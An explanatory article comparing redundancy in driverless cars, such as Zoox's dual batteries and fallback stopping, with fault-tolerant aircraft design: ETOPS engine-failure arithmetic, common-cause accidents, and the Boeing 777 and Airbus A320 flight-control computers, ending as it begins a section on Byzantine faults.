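# Redundant engines and backup systems in self-driving vehicles, compared with fault-tolerant design in aircraft

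## Redundancy: the basic ideas and arithmetic

Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. Airliners depend on it throughout. A twin-engine jet can fly on and land after one engine stops, and it can continue its flight after losing one flight computer because others do the same work. Several companies now run cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, which raises the question of whether a second engine, computer and set of brakes could make a driverless car safe in the same way.

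Makers of road vehicles have adopted a good deal of aircraft practice. But a car can usually stop within a minute and an aircraft cannot, so a car's backup often has much less to do, though stopping is not always safe. Weight also matters. If duplicate electric motors steer the car and no human ever will, the car may no longer need a steering column or pedals.

### Channels and what defeats them

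A channel is a complete path from input to output that can do the job by itself, such as a camera, computer, battery and steering motor that together can keep a car in its lane. *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (Lala and Harper, 1994) uses the word more narrowly, for one computer with its own memory and connections. Its conditions for keeping a fault inside one channel apply to both meanings. Each channel needs its own power supply and clock, and enough electrical isolation to withstand a short circuit at the highest voltage present.

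A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone causes the loss of a function. The Apollo command module's guidance computer was one, because severe weight limits meant it had no duplicate. Lala and Harper report that this type of computer ran for more than 100,000 hours in total without a recorded permanent failure. A single point of failure is therefore not always a design mistake, but it does make safety depend entirely on the quality of one part.

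A latent fault is a failure in a backup that goes unnoticed until the backup is needed, such as a spare battery that went flat weeks ago without triggering a warning light. Latent faults are a problem because the machine keeps working normally, so people still believe it has two working channels when it has only one.

A common-cause failure is one event or defect that disables several channels together, as when the same programming error stops every computer at once, or two computers lose the one battery that powers them both. *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008), written for NASA, lists other sources: mistakes in the design of a processor, compiler errors, manufacturing defects, lightning, and reliance on a single source of power. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for certifying large aircraft, defines redundancy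 as more than one independent means of performing a function. It counts any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

Dissimilar redundancy means channels built from different hardware, software or physical principles, so that they are less likely to share a defect. The Space Shuttle had five flight computers with identical hardware. Four primary computers ran the same software, and the fifth ran a program written by a separate team. A programming error in the four would probably not also be in the fifth, but a processor flaw would be in all five. Tordeux, Julitz and colleagues (2024), in *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0*, distinguish this from separation, which means placing the channels in different parts of the vehicle so that one fire or impact does not reach them all. Separation does not protect against a shared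 programming error, so a designer concerned about both fires and programming errors needs both methods.

### Comparing, voting and switching off

Lala and Harper warn that "redundancy alone does not guarantee fault tolerance." Extra parts guarantee only more faults, since there are more parts to break. Redundancy helps only if the machine can find the faulty channel and remove it from control.

Identifying a failed channel is easy when it goes dead, but harder when it keeps running and produces wrong answers. Suppose a car has two steering computers, and one commands five degrees left while the other commands straight ahead. Comparing the outputs reveals that there is a fault, but not which output is wrong. A pilot or driver might look out of the window and see which was wrong. Without a person, the car needs information beyond the two outputs.

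A third channel supplies it. If two computers command straight ahead and one commands five degrees left, a voter (a circuit or program that compares the outputs) passes on the majority command, and the odd one out is probably faulty. Computers that run in step on identical inputs can match bit for bit. Sensor readings never match exactly, so designers often take the middle of the three values instead. Butler explains that if one reading is faulty, it is either an extreme, in which case the middle value is good, or the middle value itself, in which case it lies between two good ones and does little harm. Voting can also be mechanical, with several motors pushing on the same part so that the working ones overpower one that pushes the wrong way.

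The alternative to voting is a self-checking pair, in which two computers do the same calculation. If their outputs differ, the pair switches itself off and another pair takes over, so the system doesn't need to identify which computer was wrong. The automatic landing system of the DC-10, a 1970s airliner, worked this way, with two identical channels, each containing paired computers that disconnected on a fault. Because a faulty computer takes a healthy one out of service with it, continued operation after a fault requires four computers, whereas voting requires three. In return, each pair follows a simple rule, good output or none, and there is no central voter that could fail. Neither method catches an error that the compared computers share, such as a bug in a program they all run, because their outputs still agree.

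Even with four channels, a vote can split two against two. In Butler's example of a command to release a parachute, two good processors report "true", two faulty ones report "false", and the voting logic could easily pick the wrong value. The usual remedy is to drop a faulty channel from the vote as soon as its fault appears, before another channel fails. This does not work for a latent fault, because the channel seems to be working and stays in the vote. If two of three channels are then faulty, the majority may be wrong.

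A single faulty channel can also defeat a three-channel system by sending different values to different computers. In another of Butler's examples, two healthy input channels read 176 and 177, while a faulty one sends 207 to one computer and 7 to another. Each computer takes the middle value, so the first gets 177 and the second gets 176. Both computers are healthy, but a voter that requires exact matches may reject one of them because their results differ. Engineers call such a fault Byzantine, after a mathematical puzzle about treacherous generals. Tolerating one Byzantine fault takes four isolated units rather than three, although the extra units can be small relay circuits rather than whole computers.

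The logic that manages redundant channels can itself be defective. According to Butler, it was the source of most of the problems engineers found in flight tests of an experimental F-16 fighter. This is a good reason not to add channels casually.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

The next thing to settle is what the machine should do once it has lost a channel. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that engineers used the standard terms loosely, with "fail-operational" sometimes covering full service after a fault and sometimes only enough service to stop. They proposed definitions that depend on whether the system is still safe, whether it still does its job, and how well:

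- A fail-operational system continues to do its full job after the failure.
- A fail-degraded system continues to do a reduced but still safe version of its job. A combustion engine's "limp home" mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly, is their example.
- A fail-safe system gives up its job and goes to a state that is safe without it, usually off or stopped.

A system that manages none of these is fail-unsafe. Each label applies to a particular fault or combination of faults, and a part can have a different label from the whole system. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with an electronic steering system in which two motors push on the same rack. When one motor fails, it goes slack, so that motor is fail-safe. If the other motor is strong enough to give full steering alone, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If the remaining motor is weaker but still adequate for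 safe driving, the steering is fail-degraded. If both motors fail while the car is moving, neither can steer it, so the steering is fail-unsafe.

Aviation uses "fail-safe" more broadly, which can mislead. For the FAA, fail-safe design means assuming that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and making sure that the result is not catastrophic. The FAA's list of ways to achieve this includes backups that allow continued function, such as "two or more engines". An airliner cannot safely shut down in cruise, so much of what aircraft engineers call fail-safe would be fail-operational or fail-degraded in automotive terms.

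How much redundancy a car needs depends on who is driving. In an ordinary car, the driver is a good backup channel. When lane-keeping software fails, it can switch itself off and leave the steering to the driver. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver. On the standard scale of vehicle automation, SAE J3016, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5, a Level 4 system drives by itself within set limits, such as a mapped city in reasonable weather. The person in a Level 4 vehicle may be asleep in the back, or there may be no one in it. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) notes that the ADS has to manage its own fallback without relying on an immediate human response. Its steering computer can safely switch off after a fault only if something else can steer.

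Instead, an ADS normally brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, the stable, usually stopped state for a trip that it cannot finish. Stolte and colleagues distinguish this from a safe state, although some standards call it one. In a safe state, the system poses no unreasonable risk. A minimal risk condition is the state the vehicle reaches after its safety mechanisms have acted, and the risk there may still be too high. For example, a car stopped in the fast lane just past a bend is probably not in a safe state, while one stopped on a quiet shoulder probably is. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under the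 earlier study's assumptions, the manoeuvre could count as unsafe.

Stopping safely also takes working equipment. Stolte and colleagues give the example of Safe Halt, a fallback built by the German research project UNICAR*agil*. While the main driving software is working, it continually sends Safe Halt an emergency path and a maximum speed for it. If the main software fails, Safe Halt follows the path to a stop, using an independent obstacle detector to avoid collisions. The vehicle as a whole is fail-safe, since it abandons the trip. But the component that switches from the normal path to the emergency one has to be fail-operational, and the brakes and steering have to work until the vehicle has stopped. So a car that only needs to stop after a failure still needs some redundancy, though less than an aircraft.

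### The arithmetic

Suppose that one channel fails on one trip in a thousand, a probability of 0.001, and that a second channel is equally reliable. (These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of any vehicle.) If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one channel makes the failure of the other no more likely, the product rule applies and the probabilities multiply:

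0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is one trip in a million, so two mediocre channels together are as reliable as one superb channel. This makes redundancy attractive, especially where laws and standards set numerical safety targets that no single part could meet. The calculation assumes that either channel can do the whole job and that control passes reliably to the working one. It also covers a whole trip, and the risk after a first failure is lower if the remaining channel has to last only until the car stops.

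Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other. Shared causes then disable both channels with probability 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. The remaining 99% of failures are independent, so they disable both channels with probability 0.00099 × 0.00099, or about 0.000001. The total is about 0.000011, eleven times the probability given by the product rule. If the first channel fails on a trip, the chance that the second also fails is therefore about eleven in a thousand, compared with one in a thousand under full independence.

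Reliability engineers call that 1% the beta factor, and the calculation built on it the beta-factor model. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, gives a method for estimating beta from a scored checklist of questions about how a system is designed and operated. The model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause disables every channel at once, and the value of beta often comes from judgement rather than from counted failures. Even so, it shows where extra hardware stops paying:

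| Arrangement | Probability of losing the function, all failures independent | The same, with 1% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Two channels, either one sufficient | 0.000001 | 0.000011 |
| Three channels, any one sufficient | 0.000000001 | 0.000010 |
| Three channels, two needed for a majority | 0.000003 | 0.000013 |

The last row follows from the general formula that Tordeux and colleagues give for systems that need a minimum number of working channels. Three voting channels are slightly worse than two channels when either of the two is enough, because any of three pairs of failures destroys the majority. But the comparison makes the two-channel design look better than it is, because it assumes that something identifies the faulty channel, which is the third channel's purpose.

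If failures are independent and any one channel is enough to keep the system working, three channels are a thousand times safer than two. If 1% of failures have a shared cause, the third channel makes almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause and a third copy has the same weakness. Cutting beta from 1% to 0.1% would lower the two-channel failure probability to about 0.000002 without adding a third channel.

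A latent fault makes the product rule misleading in a different way. If nobody checks the backup for a hundred trips, the chance that it has already failed on an average trip is about 5%, and the chance of losing both channels rises from one in a million to about fifty in a million. Testing the backup before each trip would remove most of that extra risk, provided the test detects the fault.

Dissimilar channels are the main way to cut beta, but they rarely bring it to zero. Radar uses radio waves and lidar uses laser light, but both can miss the same obstacle even when neither has broken down. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that recognition software sometimes struggles to separate a stationary object from its background, which raises the chance that both sensors miss it. Multiplying the two miss rates would understate the chance of a joint miss, because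 the stationary objects that radar misses are disproportionately the ones that lidar misses too.

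## Twin-engine airliners, and whether a car needs a second engine

Radar and lidar inherently share some blind spots, but two jet engines on opposite wings share far fewer causes of failure. Their failures are therefore nearly independent, as the product rule requires. The limits on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport depend on that rule.

### What the second engine is for

The second engine matters most during take-off. Before each flight the pilots work out a decision speed, known as V1. Up to that speed they can still stop on the runway if an engine fails. Beyond it they may run out of runway, so they continue the take-off on the other engine. For an Air India Boeing 787 that left Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025, V1 was 153 knots (283 km/h), and the aircraft left the ground six seconds after reaching it, according to the *Preliminary Report* (2025) by India's Aircraft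 Accident Investigation Bureau.

A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine during takeoff may need to clear hills or buildings ahead, so US certification rules require it to climb at a gradient of at least 2.4%, or 24 metres per kilometre flown, once its wheels are up. Each engine has to be powerful enough to manage this alone, so a twin with both engines running has far more thrust than it needs. On one engine it usually cannot hold its normal cruising altitude, and it continues lower and more slowly. In the automotive terms introduced earlier, its propulsion is fail-degraded.

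When one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails, the other has to last until the aircraft reaches an airport. Exposure time is how long a system's remaining channels must work after a first failure. For the airliner, it may be a quarter of an hour after a failure on take-off, or several hours after a failure over the middle of an ocean.

### The rules for long flights on two engines

Regulators once required twinjets to stay within 60 minutes of a diversion airfield, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. The rules that now let them fly farther from one are called ETOPS, for extended operations. An ETOPS limit is given in minutes but defines a distance. The FAA's *Appendix G to Part 135* (2012), which covers charter and commuter flights, bases that distance on one-engine cruising speed in still air, so a diversion into a headwind can take longer than the stated limit.

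The approval covers a particular combination of aircraft and engine. If a manufacturer applies based on service experience, the FAA normally wants at least 250,000 engine-hours from the world fleet, and it checks the average rate of in-flight shutdowns over twelve months. For diversions of up to 180 minutes, the FAA requires the fleet to maintain a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one per 50,000 hours.

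At that rate, there would be about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. That is enough experience to estimate roughly how often one engine stops, but far too little to measure how often both stop on the same flight, so the second figure has to be calculated.

Each engine shuts down 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. Either of the two can be the first to go, so the rate of first failures is 4 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If the nearest airport is three hours away, the chance that the other engine also stops on the way is 3 × 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 6 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two gives:

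4 × 10⁻⁵ × 6 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

That is about one double failure in 400 million flight hours. In general, for a shutdown rate λ and an exposure time T, the result is 2λ²T. Doubling the length of the diversion doubles the risk, while halving the shutdown rate cuts it to a quarter. The FAA demands lower rates for longer diversions, which keeps the product from growing:

| Longest diversion | Permitted shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Independent loss of both engines, per billion flight hours |
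|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes, at first | 0.05 | 10 |
| 120 minutes, after operators have made the required corrections | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| Beyond 180 minutes (calculated for five hours) | 0.01 | 1.0 |

Except in the first row, these figures are close to the one in a billion flight hours that certification guidance uses for catastrophic failures. The calculation is pessimistic because it treats every hour of the flight as if the aircraft were at its furthest point from an airport, but it is also optimistic because the surviving engine works harder than usual and may be more likely to fail.

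The assumption of independence matters much more than either. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1% of shutdowns have a cause that also stops the other engine. Both engines would then stop together 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour, about 80 times the rate if shutdowns were independent. Shared causes would add no more risk than coincidence only if they accounted for at most about one shutdown in 8,000. The case for flying twins across oceans therefore requires both a low shutdown rate and evidence that whatever stops one engine will very rarely stop both.

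Some ETOPS rules address this. US airlines must generally avoid working on the same system of both engines during one maintenance visit, because one misunderstood instruction could disable both. If they cannot avoid it, a different technician must work on each engine or a second qualified person must supervise. For routes beyond 180 minutes, the FAA also requires airlines to hold a 180-minute approval already and to plan within 180 minutes where they can. A spare engine does not protect against some other dangers of being far from land, and the FAA (2007) also considered cargo fires, loss of cabin pressure and running out of fuel when it wrote the current rules.

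### Three flights that lost both engines

On 17 January 2008, British Airways Flight 38, a Boeing 777 from Beijing, was about to land at London Heathrow. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2010), the right engine stopped responding to commands for more power at 720 feet above the ground, and its thrust fell. The left engine did the same seven seconds later. The aircraft came down about 330 metres short of the runway. AeroSafety World (2010), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, reports that one of the 136 passengers was seriously injured and that the aircraft was damaged beyond economic repair.

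Water occurs naturally in jet fuel, and on this flight it had frozen inside the fuel system. The ice came loose from the pipes and blocked the fuel-oil heat exchangers, which use hot engine oil to warm the fuel. Each engine had its own exchanger, but both had the same design and had received similarly cold fuel for the same number of hours, so the same weakness appeared in both almost at once. Safety requirements did not cover this kind of ice because the risk was "unrecognised at that time", according to investigators quoted in The Independent's *Ice 'probable cause' of Heathrow crash-landing* (2010).

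The seven-second gap is strong evidence of a shared cause. At the ETOPS rate, the chance of a healthy engine stopping by coincidence within seven seconds of the other is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 26 million. A shared weakness does not always disable both engines, though. Later in 2008, the same kind of ice reduced the power of one engine on another 777 in cruise, and the other engine kept running. The beta-factor model is too pessimistic for cases like this one because it assumes that a shared cause disables both engines.

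US Airways 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet after taking off from New York's LaGuardia Airport on 15 January 2009. Both engines lost nearly all their thrust at almost the same moment. The pilots landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The shared cause came from outside the aircraft. Mounting the engines on separate wings helps keep a fire or burst part in one from reaching the other, but the flock was wide enough to hit both. Dissimilar engines would probably have done no better, since geese can disable engines of either make.

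The two engines on Air India 171, the 787 from Ahmedabad, had run for about 27,800 and 33,400 hours, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, and the airline had installed them five weeks apart. These differences made it less likely that both would wear out or suffer from the same maintenance mistake on one flight. But about three seconds after lift-off, the two cockpit fuel switches moved from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart, and both engines lost their fuel supply. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

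The engines themselves may have been working perfectly. They were separate machines, but the switches for shutting them down sat side by side within reach of the same people. Airliners need these switches so that pilots can cut off fuel to a burning engine. The engines' independence therefore also depends on what can move the two switches.

Investigators have not explained why the fuel switches moved. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other says he did not. The preliminary report drew no conclusions and assigned no blame, as Fortune (2025) noted. In 2018 the FAA had warned that the locking feature on similar switches might be disengaged on some Boeing aircraft, but the inspections it suggested were voluntary and Air India had not carried them out. India's government told Parliament on 30 July 2026 that the switches showed no defect, according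 to the aviation blog MiGFlug's *Air India’s Fuel Switch Passed Every Test* (2026). On 18 November it told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stage and asked for two to three more weeks, as reported in Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). The captain's father has petitioned the court for an independent investigation. The final report was still pending in early December.

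All three aircraft lost power within a few minutes of a runway, and the second engine failed so soon after the first that the ETOPS limit on diversion time made no difference. The pilots could reverse the Air India fault, but they had too little time. The switches returned to RUN ten and fourteen seconds after the cutoff, according to the passage of the preliminary report quoted by the travel blog Live From A Lounge. The engines began to relight automatically, but the aircraft was too low for them to recover.

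### What a car loses with its drive power

A car that loses power for fourteen seconds usually rolls, then drives on when the power returns. If the power does not return, the car can still steer and brake, provided the separate low-voltage supply to those systems is working. It can coast for about a kilometre from 100 km/h on a level road, and for a few hundred metres from city speeds, which is often enough to reach a shoulder or a side street.

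A car needs a second engine, if at all, to avoid stopping in a bad place, such as a tunnel, a motorway lane with no shoulder, a level crossing, or the middle of a left turn across oncoming traffic, whereas an airliner needs one to avoid falling out of control. Momentum helps least when the car is moving slowly or uphill, and a car that loses power while waiting at a junction has none. A second source of drive also gets passengers to their destination and keeps the car out of other people's way, but most of these benefits concern convenience and traffic more than survival.

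The short exposure time also makes the reliability target much easier to meet. Suppose that each of two electric motors fails once in 10,000 hours (an invented figure, five times the ETOPS rate), and that after one fails the other has to work for one more minute to get the car off the road. The formula 2λ²T then gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ double failures per hour, roughly a seventh of the figure for the airliner. Two fairly ordinary motors are therefore more than enough if they fail independently.

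The motors in most two-motor electric cars are only partly independent. Manufacturers usually fit one motor to each axle for grip and acceleration, but both draw on the same high-voltage battery through the same main switches, so both stop if the battery disconnects. If one motor or its electronics fails, the other may be able to move the car with less power, provided the control software allows it and the failed motor turns freely. Some electrical faults make a motor drag on its axle.

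Suppose, for illustration, that a car's motor and battery each fail once in 10,000 hours. A car with one motor would then lose its drive twice in that time. A second motor would prevent nearly all the losses caused by motor failure but none of those caused by battery failure, so the car would still lose its drive about once in 10,000 hours. A third motor would add almost nothing, and any further improvement would have to come from the battery.

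### Zoox's two batteries

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, built its vehicle with two high-voltage batteries and two drive motors, wired so that either battery can power either motor (Zoox, 2021). If the front battery and the rear motor both fail, the rear battery can still run the front motor.

The cross-connection makes the car more likely to keep drive after two of these four parts fail. There are six possible pairs of failures. If each battery could power only its own motor, four of the six would leave the car without drive. With the cross-connection, the car loses drive in only two cases, when both batteries or both motors fail. But a connection between channels can also carry a fault from one to the other, so the car has to be able to disconnect a bad battery quickly. Airliners face a similar choice with fuel. Each engine normally draws from its own side, and the pilots can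 open a crossfeed valve when they need to.

According to Zoox, if one of the car's two batteries is faulty, it can disconnect itself. The other then powers everything "with no loss in vehicle function", and the car can finish its trip or return to base. Two converters turn high voltage into the 12 volts that run the steering, brakes and other systems. If both batteries or both converters fail, two 12-volt packs should let the car pull over, switch on its hazard lights and open its doors.

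If both converters fail, the motors may still have high-voltage power, so the car could drive to the side before the 12-volt packs run down. If both main batteries fail, the car can still steer and brake, but it can only coast. It would have little momentum for coasting because it is limited to low speeds. In September 2025, Zoox's driverless service was restricted to roads with speed limits of up to 40 mph in Foster City, California, and 25 mph in San Francisco.

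According to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), the second battery takes over only after a failure that is not safety-critical. After a safety-critical failure of either battery, the car disables the whole high-voltage system. This is presumably for faults such as overheating or damaged insulation, where leaving the power on could start a fire or electrocute someone. Shutting everything down is sensible for a car, which can stop, but an airliner over the ocean has to keep one engine running even if the other has a dangerous fault.

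It also means that one failure can leave the car with no drive power, despite the two batteries and two motors. Zoox (2025) advertises a battery and powertrain "designed without any single point of failure", but the exception makes that claim too strong for drive power. The more careful 2021 wording describes the aim as having no single point of failure "from a safety perspective". A car that loses drive power but coasts to a safe stop may still meet that aim, depending on where it stops.

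Moving a stuck Zoox vehicle out of the way is laborious. It weighs 2,650 kg, and towing it with its wheels on the ground would damage it. The support team cannot release the electronic parking brake, so a crew has to put skates under all four wheels and winch the car onto a flatbed truck. If no support staff are available, a vehicle with push bumpers can move it, but this may damage its sensors. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, said in 2024 that towing was the worst case for a stuck vehicle and that such cases were "very rare", as Fortune (2024) reported. The car has no steering wheel, so nobody can drive it away after a software fault. After a complete loss of drive power, a steering wheel would help only if someone could also push the car.

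## Flight controls on the Boeing 777 and Airbus A320

An airliner that loses both engines can still glide, as the A320 that landed on the Hudson did. A fault in the elevators, the hinged tail panels that pitch the nose up or down, may leave the pilots much less time. If the elevators swing the wrong way at cruising speed, the aircraft could break up within seconds. Manufacturers therefore give the flight controls more channels than the engines. The Boeing 777 has three main flight computers and the Airbus A320 has five for pitch and roll, but the two companies organised them very differently.

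Both aircraft are fly-by-wire: electrical signals carry the pilot's commands to the wings and tail instead of steel cables. Cables needed pulleys, brackets and supports along the length of the aircraft, and mechanics had to adjust them as they stretched. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a chapter by a Boeing engineer, lists lower weight as a main benefit of removing them. The computers also react much faster than an alert pilot, so Boeing could make the control surfaces smaller. But a manufacturer can make these changes only if the electronics are at least as dependable as the cables were.

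### One command through the 777

Suppose the captain of a 777 pulls back on the control column to raise the nose. The command then passes through five steps:

1. Sensors on the column turn its movement into electrical signals. A mechanical link joins the two pilots' columns, so they cannot send conflicting commands.
2. Four actuator control units convert the signals into numbers and send them out on three data buses, which are shared cables that many devices can read. (An actuator is the motor or hydraulic cylinder that moves a control surface.)
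3. Three primary flight computers read the numbers and calculate how far each surface should move. They add automatic corrections, such as small rudder movements that stop the tail from swaying.
4. The computers exchange their results, and each one sends the middle value back over the buses.
5. The actuator control units turn that value into an analogue signal for each actuator and keep adjusting it until the surface reaches the right position.

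If the three computers calculate elevator movements of 4.0, 4.1 and 9.0 degrees, all three send the middle value, 4.1. Even the computer that calculated 9.0 sends 4.1, unless its fault has also damaged the step that selects the middle value. The actuator control units therefore normally receive the same command from every computer.

Each flight computer reads all three buses to compare its result with the others, but transmits on only one. A faulty computer that continuously sends meaningless data may block all other traffic on a bus. Because it can transmit on only one, the other two computers still have clear buses. If every computer could transmit on every bus, a single fault could cut off all communication.

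Each computer also contains three lanes, making nine in the aircraft, and each lane has a processor that does the whole calculation. One lane transmits while all three compare results. If one lane's result differs, the other two take it out of service and the computer carries on. Bartley calls the lanes identical, but although they do the same job, their hardware differs. *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (Yeh, 2005), a patent application by Boeing engineer Ying Chin Yeh, explains that the three lanes in a computer use dissimilar processors and compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. The processors were an Intel 80486, a Motorola 68040 and an AMD 29050.

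The different processors protect against what Yeh calls generic errors, which are common to every unit of one type. If all the Intel processors made the same arithmetic mistake at the same moment, each computer would lose one lane and keep two good ones, whereas if all nine lanes used Intel processors, they would all produce the same wrong answer.

### Actuators, hydraulics and power

Even a correct command cannot move a control surface if a leak has drained the hydraulic fluid. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in all the hardware as central to the design, including hydraulic and electrical power as well as computers and communication. The 777 has three separate hydraulic systems. Each elevator and aileron has two actuators, and the rudder has three, with each surface's actuators powered by different hydraulic systems. Each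 spoiler, a panel on top of the wing that disrupts the airflow, has only one actuator, but the aircraft has enough spoilers to tolerate losing a few.

The four actuator control units divide the actuators among themselves. If one unit fails, some surfaces lose one of their actuators and some pairs of spoilers stop working. According to Bartley, the pilot would notice little or no difference in handling.

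Fluid trapped in a failed hydraulic actuator would hold the control surface still, and the healthy actuator would have to push against it. On the ailerons and rudder, a valve prevents this by letting fluid flow freely through the failed actuator, so the other can move the surface. On the elevators, the failed actuator lets the surface move but limits its speed, because a loose surface can start to flutter, a vibration violent enough to tear it off. If the second actuator on an elevator also fails, both lock and hold the surface in place, and the pilots still have the elevator on the other side.

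Boeing keeps all the actuators on a surface working continuously. Because they share the load, each can be smaller than one working alone. However, no two actuators and their sensors are exactly alike, so one may push the surface towards 4.0 degrees while its neighbour pushes towards 4.1, which twists it. Pressure sensors measure the mismatch, and the flight computers adjust each command slightly until the pressures are equal. Without this correction, Boeing would have needed stronger and much heavier surfaces.

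The electronics have three dedicated power supplies, fed by two small dedicated generators on each engine. If these generators stop, the supplies can draw on the aircraft's main electrical system, batteries, or a small wind-driven turbine that drops into the airstream. The turbine matters most if both engines fail, because the aircraft then loses most of its generators as well as its thrust.

### What is left after each computer failure

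When one of the 777's three flight computers fails, the pilots lose only a backup. The other two still supply every command, but with two values there is no middle one to select.

After a second failure, the last computer can control the aircraft alone, and its three lanes still check one another. A design with three single-processor computers would have no check left after two failures.

After the third failure, the aircraft switches to direct mode. The actuator control units ignore the flight computers and move the surfaces directly in response to the column and pedals. Pilots can also select this mode with a switch, for example if they suspect that all the computers are wrong. They keep powered control of the aircraft, but lose the autopilot, the automatic rudder correction after an engine failure, and the protections that make the controls heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall, excessive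 speed or a steep bank. Since the actuator control units are mainly analogue, a programming error in the flight computers should not affect direct mode. Direct mode provides dissimilar redundancy by being simpler than the system it replaces.

The 777 has a secondary mode between normal and direct mode. The computers still work in this mode, but they turn off the protections because they lack good data, for example after losing all airspeed information. Bartley reports that a 777 can fly for a long time in secondary mode, but airlines are not allowed to start a flight in it.

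Boeing kept a mechanical cable link on the 777 to two spoilers and to the trim system, which tilts the whole horizontal tail. *Boeing's Seventh Wonder* (Norris, 1995) describes this link as the last resort that would let the crew keep flying the aircraft, though with less control than usual.

Some of the redundancy serves airlines' schedules more than safety in flight. A 777 may carry passengers for ten days with two of its nine lanes out of order, if they are in different computers, and for one day with an entire computer out of order. A computer that has lost one lane can still detect a disagreement between the remaining lanes, but it can't determine which is right. The aircraft is safe enough to fly in that state, so the airline can repair it at its own base instead of cancelling a flight at the airport where the fault appeared.

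### The Airbus alternative

The A320 entered service in 1988, seven years before the 777. It has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). The aviation reference site PlaneFYI's *Flight Control Computer* describes the two types of computer as having dissimilar hardware and software, to guard against shared design faults.

Each computer is a self-checking pair, like those on the DC-10, except that its two halves run separately written programs. The command half calculates where the surfaces should go and drives the actuators, while the monitor half checks the result against its own calculation. The computer switches itself off if the two results differ by too much for too long.

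On the A320, only one computer controls a given surface at a time, so there is no voting between computers. ELAC 2 normally controls the elevators. If it fails, ELAC 1 takes over, followed by a SEC if ELAC 1 also fails. As a backup to all of these computers, the pilots have a mechanical trim wheel for the horizontal tail and a mechanical link to the rudder. Each elevator has two actuators, as on the 777, but normally one moves the surface while the other only damps it.

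An A320 flight in March 1996 went partway down this list. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the crew received a fault message for the pitch function of ELAC 2 at 37,000 feet. The message cleared, but a few minutes later the aircraft jumped about 100 feet up and down. During a descent to 35,000 feet, a similar message appeared for ELAC 1. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Detroit, and none of the 110 people on board were injured. Airbus added the second type of computer in case both computers of one type developed faults.

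The two designs differ most in how they respond to errors that several processors share:

| What goes wrong | Boeing 777 | Airbus A320 |
|---|---|---|
| One processor gives a wrong answer | Two other lanes outvote it, and the computer keeps working | The computer switches itself off, and another takes over |
| Every processor of one type fails at once | Each computer loses one of its three lanes | Computers of the other type take over |
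| The control program contains a mistake | All nine lanes may make the mistake together | The command and monitor programs may disagree, which switches the computer off |
| The written requirements contain a mistake | Every lane may follow it | Every program may follow it |

The third row depends on how the 777's software was developed. Ken Garlington, a Lockheed engineer, recalled in an online discussion, *Ada / Boeing 777* (1996), that all three types of lane ran the same source code through different compilers. His account is second-hand, but it fits Yeh's description, which mentions different processors and compilers but not different programs. Using three compilers protects against a mistake in one of them, but not against a mistake in the source code, such as a plus sign where there should be a minus. On the A320, a separately written program is more likely to catch that mistake, although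 experiments have found that independent programmers sometimes make the same errors.

Neither design is clearly cheaper. The 777's nine lanes and the A320's ten computer halves need about the same number of processors. Boeing had to write and check one program of about 132,000 lines, according to Norris, while Airbus had four (command and monitor programs for each of the two types of computer). Airbus may have to make every later change to the control rules in several programs and run several rounds of testing.

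Yeh considered the 777's arrangement expensive because it relied heavily on hardware, and his patent application proposes two dissimilar lanes per computer instead of three. With two lanes, a flaw in one type of processor would make the lanes disagree in every computer at once. No computer could identify the correct lane, so all of them might switch off. Yeh calls that design fail-passive (it stops without sending a harmful command) and the three-lane one fail-operational. In an airliner, the third lane is therefore worth the expense unless something else can take over, such as the A320's second type of computer.

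### Byzantine faults, SIFT and FTMP

Redundant computers must start from the same information, whether they vote or work in pairs, but a Byzantine fault gives them different values. Even a worn-out component can cause this, by sending a pulse so weak that one receiver registers it and another misses it or registers it slightly later.

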